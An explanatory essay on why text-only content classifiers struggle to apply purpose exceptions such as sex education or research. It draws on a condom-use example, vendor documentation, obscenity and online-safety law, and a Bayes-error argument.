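# Writing purpose-based exceptions into content classifiers that see only the text

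## Purpose exceptions and text classifiers: the basic terms

A purpose exception is a rule that permits otherwise restricted material because it serves an end such as education, medicine, research or art. Laws, ratings codes and online platforms' content policies contain such exceptions. A text-only classifier is a program that labels a passage as allowed or not from its words alone, with no data on who wrote it, where it appears or who will read it. Schools, employers, platforms and AI developers use classifiers to apply content rules to far more text than people could read. Purpose exceptions are difficult for text-only classifiers to apply because a purpose often depends on facts outside the words.

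A short passage on condom use makes the problem concrete:

> Roll the condom all the way down the erect penis before any contact with your partner's vagina, anus or mouth. After ejaculation, hold the rim at the base and withdraw while the penis is still hard.

A sexual health clinic could print these two sentences in a leaflet, a teacher could put them on a school worksheet, and a writer of erotica could give them, word for word, to a character in the middle of a sex scene.

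A rule against sexual material is usually meant to keep erotica away from children, or out of places such as offices. The leaflet prevents infections and unwanted pregnancies, so removing it would do harm without serving that aim. The worksheet has the same use, and a teacher uses it with a class of known age, so a rule might allow it there and still keep it from much younger pupils. In the story, the sentences help to arouse the reader, so there is no reason to exempt them from a rule that restricts erotica. Legal exceptions depend on facts of this kind, though which facts matter varies between statutes and ratings codes.

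The passage contains none of those facts, so a text-only classifier gives the two sentences the same score whichever document they came from. If the rule permits the leaflet and the worksheet but restricts the story, the classifier must get either the story or the other two wrong. Better training cannot fix this, because the three inputs are identical.

That argument assumes that the classifier receives only the passage. If it received the whole story, the surrounding paragraphs would probably make clear that the passage was from erotic fiction. Tone is a weaker guide than one might expect, since real health advice is not always clinical. The condom guide on Be in the Know, a sexual health website, ends by suggesting that partners make the condom "part of the fun" and "keep stimulating each other as the condom goes on". Out of context, that line would fit the erotic story better than the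 leaflet.

### From text to score to action

Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* describes classifiers as models that sort data such as posts into classes. Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, adjusting it until its outputs come close to the labels. The trained classifier then gives a new passage a numerical score for each class.

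OpenAI's *Moderation* documents a free content-checking service that developers can call from their own software. The service gives each input a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories. A higher score means the model is more confident that the input belongs in the category. In the sample result, for a frame from a war film, violence scores about 0.86, graphic violence about 0.38 and sexual content less than 0.000001. Of these, the service flags only violence.

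Scores from different vendors do not all measure the same thing. AWS's *Score definitions*, which documents safety checks on Amazon's Bedrock service, defines a severity score with six possible values from 0 to 1. This score measures how strongly the content matches a category's definition, not the model's confidence. A middling confidence score for the condom passage suggests that the classification is uncertain, which is a reason to ask a person. A middling severity score suggests that the passage is moderately sexual, and a model might return that score with complete confidence.

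Neither number blocks text by itself. AWS says so, and OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals, not as "an automatic blocking decision". Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Moderation API, another vendor, defines it as the cutoff at which a probability flips a policy's flag from false to true. The system may then block the text, put it behind an age check, send it to a reviewer or just log it.

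A system can act on a classifier's score almost directly. *openai moderation*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a wrapper around OpenAI's service that takes a string of text and marks it invalid if OpenAI flags it or if any of its thirteen category scores exceeds the threshold.

To define the terms for errors, suppose a classifier checks 1,000 passages. A careful reader who knew the rule and the setting of each passage would restrict 100 of them and permit the other 900.

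| | Classifier flags | Classifier lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule restricts | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Rule permits | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |

A false positive is a permitted item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a restricted item that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that the classifier flags. If it flags 45 of 900 permitted items, the rate is 5%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. If the same classifier flags 125 items in total, including those 45, that share is 36%. A vendor and a critic can therefore quote different figures for the same classifier, and both can be accurate.

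The false-positive rate can also be low overall but high for exempt material, meaning the material that a purpose exception protects. If 50 of the 900 permitted passages give sexual health advice and 30 of the 45 false positives are among them, the false-positive rate is 60% for health advice and under 2% for the other permitted passages.

Stream's lesson for moderators, *confidence scores*, explains that a higher threshold reduces false positives but misses more harmful content, and a lower one does the reverse. In the example, a higher threshold might cut false positives from 45 to 20 but raise false negatives from 20 to 40. It would not separate the leaflet from the story, because the passage they share gets the same score in both, so the classifier would flag both copies or neither.

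Over-blocking means blocking, removing or restricting material that the rule permits. A false positive often leads to over-blocking, but either can occur without the other. If a reviewer clears the leaflet before anyone acts on the flag, the false positive causes no over-blocking. Over-blocking can also happen with no classifier involved, for instance when somebody adds the wrong website to a blocklist.

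### Where the classifiers work

Content classifiers are used mostly in web filters, platform moderation, guard models around chatbots, and training-data filters. These systems differ mainly in what they receive besides the text, and some do not receive the text at all.

A web filter controls which pages a device may open, usually on behalf of a school or an employer. It works largely by address. A vendor sorts websites into categories in advance, and the filter looks up the category when somebody follows a link. Text classifiers help with the sorting. Microsoft, whose Edge browser includes such a filter, describes more than 250 content analysis engines that review text and images, backed by people who inspect sites. The sorting can therefore draw on a good deal of context. When somebody clicks a link, though, the filter has only the address and the administrator's settings, so it allows or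 blocks the condom passage along with the rest of the site.

That unit fits much of the web poorly. *Web Category Filtering*, an essay by an engineer who works on Microsoft Defender, calls perfect category filtering impossible, partly because many sites host content from several categories and partly because the choice of category is subjective. Administrators can override a category they disagree with. Schemes that let sites declare their own categories might have given some information about purpose, but according to the essay, none of them gained adoption.

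A website's address can be misleading. Citizen Lab's *Blue Coat Errors* (2014) describes a website that Blue Coat, a filtering company, had blacklisted as pornography at one address and categorized as "Charitable Organizations and Sex Education" at another. Citizen Lab suggested that Blue Coat's crawler might have visited the two addresses at different times, before and after a change of threshold.

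In platform moderation, the unit is usually a post, comment or message. Many platforms buy the classifier from a vendor such as Hive. According to the overview in Hive's *Text Moderation*, the text model accepts at most 1,024 characters. The sample request contains the text and, optionally, its language, but has no field for the account, thread or page. The condom passage would fit easily within the limit, but a full leaflet might have to be split, and whoever split it would decide which sentences the classifier scored without the surrounding text.

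Platforms hold much more information than that, and some now use it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes systems that examine profile details and posting patterns to catch impersonators. Meta (2026) also reports that one system stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location with a password change and profile edits. For adult sexual solicitation, the area closest to the condom passage, Meta doesn't say what information its newer systems use. It reports only that they caught twice as much violating content as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These figures don't show how the systems treat health advice.

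The role of automation on platforms has changed. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that automated moderation must be temporary. The group's York and McSherry (2026) now expect it to last, as the title *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* indicates.

A guard model is a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of a chatbot. OpenAI's service can do this, returning separate sets of scores for the input and the generated reply. It can also check material that the chatbot exchanges with other software when that material appears in the conversation. A guard model may therefore have more context than a single post would provide, if the developer passes it the whole exchange. The text still doesn't show whether the person asking about condoms is a nurse, a pupil or a novelist unless that person says so, and even then the model can't verify the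 claim from the text. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

Training-data filters remove documents before a language model learns from them. Many pipelines filter first by web address. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual collection built by applying a blocklist of adult web addresses before extracting text from the pages. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) likewise removes documents from domains associated with adult content before any content analysis. Unlike a text-only classifier, this kind of filter uses only the address. A condom leaflet on a clinic's website passes this stage unless someone has blocklisted the clinic by mistake.

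A few such mistakes can have a large effect. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports a test in which a blocklist with about 4.6 million entries matched 6.04 million of 832 million pages. Fewer than a hundred wrongly listed domains, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, accounted for a significant portion of what the list removed. The Université Toulouse Capitole maintains a public blocklist. According to the description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *UT1 Blacklists*, it has about 4.6 million entries under "adult" and 20 in a separate category for sex education sites that "can be misdetected as porn".

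Other training-data filters do read the page. The classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) takes up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a web page's text, but not the page's address or author. For each kind of harm, it labels the page Safe, Topical or Toxic. The Topical label is for material that the developers want to keep, such as clinical sexual health resources.

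### How commercial category schemes separate purposes

Like the Topical label, some commercial schemes try to build a purpose exception into the categories themselves. In Edge's list, Microsoft defines "sex education" as sites that discuss sex "in an informative and nonvoyeuristic way", including contraception and advice on preventing infection. A separate category, "pornography / sexually explicit", covers explicit content in images or text and "any form of sexually oriented material". Read literally, that last phrase also covers the clinic's leaflet. The published definitions give no rule for choosing when a site fits both categories, so the outcome depends on the engines and the human reviewers. WatchGuard's *About WebBlocker Categories (FireCloud)* similarly separates "Sex Education" from "Sex", which covers sites that depict or graphically describe sexual acts, and from "Adult Content",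 which includes erotica. Because both schemes sort sites, a school that permits the sex education category and blocks the others will get good results for a clinic's site but poor ones for a blogging platform that hosts both leaflets and erotica.

Hive's *Text Moderation* describes a classifier that sorts passages into four sexual levels, from 0 (non-sexual) to 3 (explicit). Level 1, the lowest level for potentially sexual text, includes sexual subject matter in an "informational, educational, or medical context", with condoms among the examples. Level 3 includes explicit mentions of genitals and sexual fluids, and Hive's example of an unmistakable reference to sex is "we hooked up last night but the condom broke".

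The condom passage could fit Level 1 because it gives instruction about contraception, or Level 3 because it names an erect penis and ejaculation. Hive puts general information about masturbation or sex toys in Level 1 and references to a particular person's use of them in Level 3. This suggests the passage might lean toward Level 1, since it addresses "your partner" without describing anyone in particular. A platform that blocks only Level 3 would block the leaflet if the model classified the passage as Level 3.

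Even correctly classifying health advice as Level 1 causes a problem on a service for children, because that level also includes flirting, pet names and sexual words used as insults. Hive notes that such content may be unsuitable for children. A customer who blocks Level 1 to stop the flirting therefore blocks the health advice too, and changing the threshold within that level does not separate the two. The customer would need their own rule or a policy-conditioned classifier, which reads a written policy together with the text.

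OpenAI includes purpose in the definition of its "sexual" category, which covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education and wellness. The idea goes back to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which put "non-erotic or contextualized" sexual content, such as medical or sex education material, in a separate subcategory and counted it as acceptable. This distinction gives the people who label training examples something definite to look for, and a model can learn the vocabulary and manner of health writing from their labels. But it cannot learn where a given copy of the condom passage will appear. Markov and colleagues acknowledged this limit in another category, where they label "I will kill you" as violence even though the same sentence may be acceptable in fiction.

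## What each legal and ratings exception depends on

Anyone who writes a purpose exception into a classifier has to identify the fact that determines whether the exception applies. For the condom passage, that fact could be what the rest of the leaflet contains, why the clinic wrote it, why somebody is now passing it on, or who will read it. Two exceptions can list the same protected purposes but depend on different facts, so a text-only classifier may be able to apply one much more fully than the other.

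### The work as a whole

Marvin Miller sold illustrated sex books by mail. Five of his advertising brochures reached a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. A jury convicted Miller of distributing obscene matter. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back and wrote the definition of obscenity that American courts still use. Obscene material has no protection under the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, so a state may ban it. A work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

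- An average person who applied community standards would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one.
- It depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
- As a whole, it lacks "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

The condition about value works as a purpose exception, and it replaced a more generous one. Seven years earlier, in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*, three justices had protected any book that was not "utterly without redeeming social value". Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the *Miller* opinion, objected that this required prosecutors to prove a negative. Under *Miller*, a little merit is not enough. Burger repeated an earlier ruling that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf does not protect an otherwise obscene book. His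 example of serious value was the medical textbook, which needs graphic descriptions of anatomy to train physicians.

The conditions about prurience and value apply to the work "taken as a whole", but the condition about offensiveness doesn't include those words. A classifier that sees one passage can therefore help establish that the passage describes intercourse explicitly, but it can't establish that the novel around it lacks serious value.

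American courts adopted the whole-work rule to stop people from judging books by their worst pages. Under Regina v. Hicklin (1868), an English case, a court could condemn a book for the effect of isolated passages on the readers most open to corruption. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in Roth v. United States (1957) because it could cover material that dealt with sex legitimately. A filter that blocks a document whenever one fragment scores above the threshold applies the Hicklin rule again, probably unintentionally.

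Long works make this worse. A novel of 100,000 words has about 600,000 characters, so Hive's limit of 1,024 characters per request would split it into almost 600 pieces. With a false-positive rate of 1% per piece, a novel with nothing restricted in it would collect about six flags. Averaging the scores would avoid this, but it would also let a pornographic book pass if it had enough nonsexual chapters, much as the Voltaire quotation was supposed to redeem an obscene one. Neither method measures literary value. A scene may matter to a novel because of what happened 200 pages earlier, and a score for the scene alone can't reflect that.

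If somebody publishes the condom passage by itself as a two-sentence post, the post is the whole work and there is no conflict. A web page is harder, because it is often unclear what counts as the whole. This problem arose with the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which restricted commercial web material that was harmful to minors. In 2003 a federal appeals court read the Act as requiring each picture or piece of writing to be judged separately from the page or site around it, and found that this did not meet the whole-work requirement. The Supreme Court kept the law on hold in 2004 for a different reason, because filtering software might protect children while restricting adults less.

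Whether a text is obscene also depends on where it is judged, because *Miller* allows juries to measure prurience and offensiveness by local standards. The same text can be obscene in one place and lawful in another. Local standards don't determine whether a work has serious value. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the court held that the test is whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work. The court also ruled in *Kaplan v. California*, decided the same day as *Miller*, that a book without pictures could be obscene.

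For children, American law adjusts the same test. The adjustment goes back to Ginsberg v. New York (1968), in which the Supreme Court allowed a state to punish a shopkeeper for selling a sixteen-year-old magazines that were legal for adults. According to the Cato Supreme Court Review's article on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), material meets the adjusted test if it appeals to the prurient interest of minors, is patently offensive for minors and, as a whole, lacks serious value for minors. Texas used a version of this wording in H.B. 1181, a 2023 law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court upheld the age checks six to three in June 2025.

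To apply the Texas law, somebody has to assess each item as a whole and then work out whether the harmful ones make up more than a third of the site. The statute gives no method of counting, so pages, files and minutes of video are all possible units. A clinic's website would fall far below a third on any of them. A site that mixes health advice with a large archive of erotica might exceed a third, and the age check could then cover the health advice as well, even though no health page would count as harmful by itself.

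Value "for minors" is also an awkward standard, because "minors" covers both a child of seven and a student of seventeen. The condom passage has obvious value for the student. In American Booksellers v. Webb (1990), a federal appeals court considered similar wording in a Georgia law and held that serious value for a reasonable seventeen-year-old was enough. On that reading, the exception doesn't depend on the actual reader's age, so a classifier with the whole text would have most of the information it needed. A school that filters by year group still has to take the reader's age into account.

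Australia treats merit as one consideration among several. Section 11 of the *Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) Act 1995* requires human classifiers to consider matters including the standards of reasonable adults, the work's literary, artistic or educational merit, its general character (including whether it is medical, legal or scientific) and the people likely to receive it. Arts Law's *Submission to the Senate Inquiry*, which a legal service for Australian artists wrote in 2011, describes artistic merit as critical in deciding whether a work, particularly a film, gets a restricted R18+ rating or a ban.

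The Australian list gives its factors no fixed weights. A model could learn from past decisions how the classification board tends to weigh them, but it would still need the complete work and some information about the audience. The factor about general character is close to a question of purpose, because a medical atlas gets its medical character largely from what its makers designed it to do.

### The producer's purpose, as the content shows it

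The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines pornography by the producer's purpose. Under Part 12, content is pornographic if its nature makes it "reasonable to assume that it was produced solely or principally" for sexual arousal, so nobody has to establish what the producer actually intended. The clinic's leaflet is outside the definition because a reasonable reader would assume that its main purpose was to prevent infections and pregnancies.

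*Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), by the communications regulator Ofcom, explains how to judge whether content is pornographic. The judgment depends on the nature of the content, considered in context, and not on the intent of whoever uploads or views it. Detailed nudity, fetish material and words such as "horny" make content more likely to be judged pornographic. A clear alternative purpose, such as education or drama, makes that less likely. Ofcom lists anatomical diagrams, sex education for children and demonstrations of intimate medical examinations as examples of content that is not pornographic.

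This test suits a classifier better than the other legal tests here because most of the evidence is in the item itself. The words "solely or principally" also help. Be in the Know's condom guide suggests making the condom "part of the fun", but that doesn't make the guide pornography, because arousal is at most a minor aim.

Ofcom still expects providers to look beyond the words. Its guidance mentions hashtags, comments, information about the user, and the group or channel where the content appeared. The Act requires providers to base their judgments on all relevant information reasonably available to them. Under section 192, how much is "reasonably available" depends partly on the provider's size and on whether people or automated systems make the judgment. A small forum with a simple classifier can probably rely on less information than a large platform. A large platform would have a harder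 time defending a judgment if it knew the post appeared in a sexual health group but didn't pass that fact to its classifier.

Much of this doesn't matter for written pornography. Services must keep pornography, among other kinds of content, away from children, but section 61, in Part 3 of the Act, excludes pornographic content that "consists only of text". The exclusion still applies if the text appears with emojis or with a non-pornographic profile picture or GIF. Websites must also check visitors' ages before showing them pornography that the site itself publishes, and section 79 makes a similar exclusion from that duty. Ofcom therefore lists written erotica and fan fiction as outside the definition of pornographic content that is harmful to children, but warns that some of it may still be inappropriate for certain age groups.

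Neither duty therefore covers the condom passage, whether it appears in the leaflet, the worksheet or the erotic story. A platform may still restrict erotic fiction under its own terms, but it can't truthfully tell users that the Act's pornography duties require it to run a text classifier on their stories.

The exclusion depends on whether a pornographic picture accompanies the words, which a text-only classifier can't see. Reading the words aloud also changes their legal position. Ofcom counts audio with graphic descriptions of sexual activity as pornographic if its main purpose is arousal, but treats erotic audiobooks as exempt if their plot or characters give them another main purpose. A classifier that checks audio transcripts could therefore receive the same words as one that checks written stories but have to apply a different rule.

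Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders have no exclusion for text. Part 3 covers content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" them, and a good purpose doesn't automatically take content out of those categories. Ofcom warns that posts about recovery can meet the definition even when the person sharing them means no harm. Ofcom also recognises that such posts may help people to recover, so without a purpose exception the rule may cover posts that do good. The lack of an exception does make part of the rule easier to automate, because instructions are usually in the text itself.

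The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) also separates works by what their makers designed them to do. Its page on the adults-only rating, *18*, defines pornography as content that, as a whole, was designed mainly for sexual arousal. Pornography that may be simulated generally gets an 18. Pornography with clear images of real sex gets an R18, which confines it to licensed sex shops and specially licensed cinemas. The board's 2009 guidelines allowed explicit images at 18 in works that genuinely set out to inform people about sexuality, safer sex and health. Under those guidelines, examiners, who watch the whole film, could allow a close-up demonstration of condom use in an 18-rated educational film but would give an R18 to a pornographic film with a very similar shot.

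The most precise rules on fragments are in the UK's *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008*, which bans possession of extreme pornographic images. An image is pornographic under this Act if one "must reasonably" assume that its purpose was arousal. This is stricter than the test in the 2023 Act, which requires only that the assumption be reasonable. If an image belongs to a series, the series can provide context, so an image that would be pornographic by itself may not be pornographic as part of a story.

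The 2008 Act also exempts images in a recording of a film that has a BBFC certificate. An extract loses that exemption if one must reasonably assume that it was cut out for sexual arousal. The same frames can be lawful in the film and, if they are extreme enough, criminal in a folder of clips. Ofcom takes a comparable approach to clips online, where a sex scene from a drama is not pornographic if it isn't graphic and its dramatic purpose is still evident in the clip. A classifier would therefore be wrong to allow every clip from a film it recognised, or to treat every extract as pornographic.

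### The distributor's purpose

For an extracted clip, the test is why somebody extracted it, not why the film-maker shot the scene. Other laws go further and treat the purpose of whoever passes on the material as decisive.

In Ginzburg v. United States (1966), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold Ralph Ginzburg's conviction for mailing obscene material. Ginzburg, a New York publisher, sold a magazine called *Eros*, a newsletter, and a book, *The Housewife's Handbook on Selective Promiscuity*. The prosecution assumed that the publications might not be obscene by themselves, so it relied on how he sold them. For example, he had tried to mail his advertising from Intercourse and Blue Ball, Pennsylvania, before settling on Middlesex, New Jersey. The Court held, in an opinion by Justice William Brennan, that when a seller's "sole emphasis is on the sexually provocative aspects" of a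 publication, that fact can decide whether it is obscene.

The *Handbook* closely resembles the condom passage. Its author had earlier sold it by mail to doctors and psychiatrists, and witnesses testified that it was useful in professional practice. Brennan didn't dispute that it might have value for such readers. But Ginzburg offered the same text to the general public and promoted it for its sexual content, and this counted against him.

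Justice Potter Stewart, one of the dissenters, pointed out that Ginzburg had been charged only with mailing obscene publications, not with pandering or titillation. It is also odd that an advertisement can change the status of a book. The court limited the principle to close cases, and applied it again after Miller's case in Splawn v. California (1977), so it remains part of American law. For a classifier, this means that outside facts can themselves be text. Ginzburg's advertising was written, so a system that received it with the book would have had the evidence that the court used.

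In the European Union, a 2021 regulation on terrorist content online exempts material disseminated for education, journalism, art or research, or to prevent or counter terrorism. Article 1(3) requires an assessment to determine the "true purpose" of the dissemination. Suppose a sympathiser posts an armed group's statement in full, and a researcher posts the same statement to an archive. The group wrote the statement as propaganda, but that doesn't distinguish the two posts.

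The regulation's recitals mention a statement's wording, context and potential to cause harm as relevant factors. A text-only classifier directly receives only the wording. If the researcher adds a paragraph of analysis, the text may be enough to show the purpose. But the exception depends on the post's "true" purpose, and the sympathiser can also add a paragraph of analysis or simply label the post as research. Once an authority has issued a removal order, the service normally has an hour to comply. When services use automated tools of their own, the regulation requires safeguards against wrongful removal, especially human checks.

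Under Australian classification law, a work that describes a terrorist act does not count as advocating it if one could reasonably consider the description merely part of public debate, entertainment or satire. This test does not depend on the work's true purpose, and a reader can usually apply it from the work alone. The European test gives more protection to an archivist who posts raw propaganda without comment, but only if somebody finds out who the archivist is.

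Germany's criminal code bans the public use of symbols of unconstitutional and terrorist organisations, including Nazi ones. The ban covers slogans and greetings as well as flags and badges, so it applies to text. It does not apply when the use serves civic education, art, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or a similar purpose. The exemption applies to a particular use of a symbol, so a Nazi greeting that is lawful in a history worksheet may be a crime at the end of an admirer's post.

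The content alone is sometimes enough to show that a use is legal, even under the German rules. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a mail-order dealer who sold anti-Nazi goods showing swastikas crossed out or smashed. The court held that a use which obviously and unambiguously expressed opposition to the organisation was not an offence. A sentence that quotes a slogan to condemn it may be equally clear. A bare slogan isn't, and neither is a character's line in a play, which can be judged only by someone who knows that it comes from a play.

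An exception can also depend on who distributes the content. The UK's *Online Safety Act* exempts recognised news publishers' content from its child-safety duties. Freelance and citizen journalists don't get this exemption, and Ofcom tells services to assess their work against the ordinary definitions of harmful content. A service can confirm that an article comes from a recognised publisher by checking the account that posted it, but not from the text alone, because anyone can paste it.

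### The recipient

In the 1950s, the Institute for Sex Research at Indiana University, founded by Alfred Kinsey, imported erotic pictures, books and other objects for its collection. Customs officers seized a shipment, and the government asked a federal court in New York to let it destroy the material as obscene. Judge Edmund Palmieri refused in United States v. 31 Photographs (1957). Because the institute restricted access to its collection, only researchers were likely to see the material, and he found no reasonable probability that it would appeal to their prurient interest. He accepted that the same material might be obscene in the hands of the general public.

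The producers of those pictures presumably wanted to arouse people, and the pictures had no clear scientific value until scientists studied them. They were exempt only because of who would see them. The case is an old decision by a single trial judge, and most of its reasoning concerned pictures, but it would apply just as well to erotic stories. Because the exemption depends on the audience, even an ideal text-only classifier would do no better with the complete collection than with a single page.

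Other rules about recipients usually concern age, as in Ginsberg's case, or why a person has the material. The 2008 Act gives people who possess an extreme image a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason for having it. Similarly, an American rule lets libraries switch off a web filter for an adult's research. In all these cases the missing fact is fairly simple, such as a date of birth or a job. A system can ask for it, but must then check the answer and protect the reader's privacy.

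### Platform rules and the purpose that viewers can see

Platforms write their own purpose exceptions, and AI developers publish comparable rules for their models. YouTube's exception, EDSA, covers educational, documentary, scientific or artistic content. According to YouTube's undated post *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*, a video that would otherwise break the rules may stay up if it offers "a compelling reason with visible context for viewers". YouTube considers factors including the title, the description and the context in the video's sound or pictures. For example, a documentary with speeches by Nazi leaders may qualify if it supplies historical context and does not aim to support their views. A video of a medical professional physically examining a patient can also qualify, despite the nudity.

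YouTube's exception requires the educational or documentary purpose to be clear from the context that the uploader provides. YouTube says that it enforces its rules regardless of the speaker's background or affiliations, so a professor's upload should get no special treatment. Footage from a news broadcast or a conference doesn't qualify automatically either. The creator therefore has to show the purpose, and can often do so by adding an explanation. As a result, most of the relevant evidence comes with the upload, whereas under the German exemption some of it may not be in the item at all.

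The post is stricter about hate speech, graphic violence, content from violent criminal organisations and COVID-19 misinformation. For these, the context must be in the video's sound or pictures, and an explanation in the title or description is not enough. It must also be clear that the creator doesn't aim to promote the offending content. A video that repeats the claim that COVID-19 doesn't exist needs to refute it directly or give more weight to the medical consensus. People often cut videos up and repost the pieces, and context within the video is more likely to stay with the footage, although a thirty-second clip can still leave it out.

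Some content gets no exception. YouTube removes both content that endangers children and footage of deadly violence filmed by the perpetrator, whatever the context. A classifier doesn't have to infer anyone's purpose in these cases, but it still has to identify the content. That is harder from text alone, because a transcript rarely shows who was filming.

A text-only classifier given a video's transcript would have the spoken context but not the pictures. One of the post's examples is a comedy "roast" with slurs, which may be acceptable if viewers can see that the target is a willing participant. In the transcript, the jokes could look like ordinary abuse. A classifier with the whole transcript, the title and the description could apply the exception fairly well to a lecture, but would do much worse with a roast, a dance or a medical demonstration with little speech.

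The table sorts the rules by the least information normally needed to apply them. "Outside facts" means anything beyond the words of the work, including pictures, advertising, the publisher's identity and the reader's age.

| Rule | Deciding fact | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| UK child-safety rule on instructions for suicide or self-harm | Whether the content gives instructions | Often a fragment |
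| UK definition of pornographic content | The purpose that a reasonable person would infer from the content | A fragment if its purpose is plain; otherwise the whole item and its context |
| *Miller v. California* | Serious value | The whole work; prurience and offensiveness also need local standards |
| Texas age-verification law | Serious value for minors, and the harmful share of the site | The whole work for each item; outside facts for the site |
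| BBFC line between pornography and sex education | What the makers designed the film to do | The whole work |
| Australian merit test | Merit, character and likely audience | The whole work and outside facts |
| YouTube's EDSA exception | A purpose that viewers can see | The whole video, and for some topics its title and description |
| UK rule on extracts from classified films | The apparent reason for the extraction | The whole recording, and the outside fact that it comes from a classified film |
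| UK exclusion for text-only pornography | Whether a pornographic picture or GIF accompanies the text | Only outside facts |
| Ginzburg v. United States | How the seller promoted the work | Only outside facts, in close cases |
| EU terrorist content regulation | The true purpose of dissemination | Usually only outside facts; added commentary may help |
| German exemption for art, research and teaching | The purpose that the use of the symbol serves | Usually only outside facts; a fragment if it plainly opposes the organisation |
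| UK exemption for news publishers | Who published the content | Only outside facts |
| United States v. 31 Photographs | Who will see the material | Only outside facts |

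## How much of a purpose the text can settle

When an exception depends on who published a text or who will read it, even the best text-only classifier makes mistakes. The number depends on how often the same text turns up both in settings where it is exempt and in settings where it is not. Suppose that a rule restricts everything in some stream of material unless a purpose exception applies. The lowest error rate that any text-only classifier could reach is then:

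$$\text{lowest possible error} = \sum_x \min\big(P(x, \text{exempt}),\; P(x, \text{not exempt})\big)$$

Here *x* is a text as the classifier receives it. P(*x*, exempt) is the probability that an item picked at random from the stream has text *x* and is exempt, and P(*x*, not exempt) is the probability that it has text *x* and is not exempt. For each text, min takes the smaller of the two probabilities, and Σ adds up the results for every text in the stream.

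Since identical texts get the same score, the classifier is wrong about either every exempt copy of a text or every non-exempt copy. The best it can do is choose the label that is wrong less often. Choosing at random for each copy wouldn't help, because the expected error rate would be an average of the two labels' error rates, which can't be lower than the smaller one.

Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error, which *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) defines as the best achievable error rate for a given distribution of data. The minimum therefore depends on the mix of text being classified as well as on the rule, so a school and a fan-fiction site could apply the same rule and have quite different minimums.

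### An invented example

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 passages about sex. It can recognise three kinds of passage from the words but can't tell passages of the same kind apart, so each kind counts as a single *x*.

| Kind of passage | Exempt | Not exempt | Best decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly instructional | 600 | 20 | Allow | 20 |
| Clearly erotic | 30 | 250 | Block | 30 |
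| Bare description | 60 | 40 | Allow | 40 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | | 90 |

The condom passage reads as instruction, so the copy in the erotic story would be one of the 20 errors in the top row. The 30 exempt erotic passages might be extracts a literature teacher set for a class. A bare description is an account of what two bodies do, with no advice and no obvious attempt to arouse.

The best rule blocks the erotic passages and allows the instructional passages and bare descriptions. It makes 90 errors, or 9%. Blocking the bare descriptions too would raise the total to 110.

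Now suppose the classifier's input also includes the publisher of each bare description. Clinics' websites published 60, of which 55 are exempt. Other sites published the remaining 40, of which 5 are exempt. The best rule now allows the clinics' descriptions and blocks the others, with 5 errors in each group. Bare descriptions cause 10 errors instead of 40, and total errors fall from 90 to 60.

However, over-blocking gets slightly worse. With the publisher, the rule blocks 35 exempt passages, up from 30, though it wrongly allows only 25 passages, down from 60. The formula counts both kinds of error equally, so someone who thinks that blocking health advice is the much worse error might prefer the old rule.

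### Why truthful context can't raise the minimum

A classifier that receives an extra fact can always ignore it, so the best classifier with the fact must be at least as good as the best one without it. The same result follows from the formula. Write *c* for the context, such as the publisher. For any text *x*:

$$\sum_c \min\big(P(x, c, \text{exempt}),\; P(x, c, \text{not exempt})\big) \;\le\; \min\big(P(x, \text{exempt}),\; P(x, \text{not exempt})\big)$$

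Each term on the left is at most P(*x*, *c*, exempt), and these probabilities sum to P(*x*, exempt) over all contexts, so the left side can't exceed P(*x*, exempt). By the same reasoning, it can't exceed P(*x*, not exempt), so it can't exceed the smaller of the two. In the example, the left side is 5 + 5 = 10 out of 1,000, and the right side is 40 out of 1,000.

Context lowers the minimum number of errors only if it changes the best decision for some text. Suppose the classifier were given the day of publication instead, and the bare descriptions split into 35 exempt and 25 non-exempt on weekdays, and 25 exempt and 15 non-exempt at weekends. Most descriptions in each group are exempt, so the best rule would still allow both groups and make 40 errors.

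This guarantee covers the best possible classifier, and a real one can use context badly. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that language models tend to mislabel comments as toxic when they address somebody as "you". Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so toxicity appeared to rise with depth when Anthropic's Claude Haiku labelled the comments, although human labels showed no such rise. When the model was also shown the comment being answered, the distortion among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of depth.

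The proof also assumes that the contexts stay the same whatever rule the classifier applies. That assumption fails if senders report their own context. Suppose the classifier relies on a form where each site declares whether it is a clinic, and the publishers of the 35 non-exempt descriptions on other sites all claim to be clinics. The classifier now allows those 35 along with the 5 from real clinics, and it still blocks the 5 exempt descriptions whose publishers answered honestly. Bare descriptions now cause 45 errors, bringing the total to 95, which is worse than having no context.

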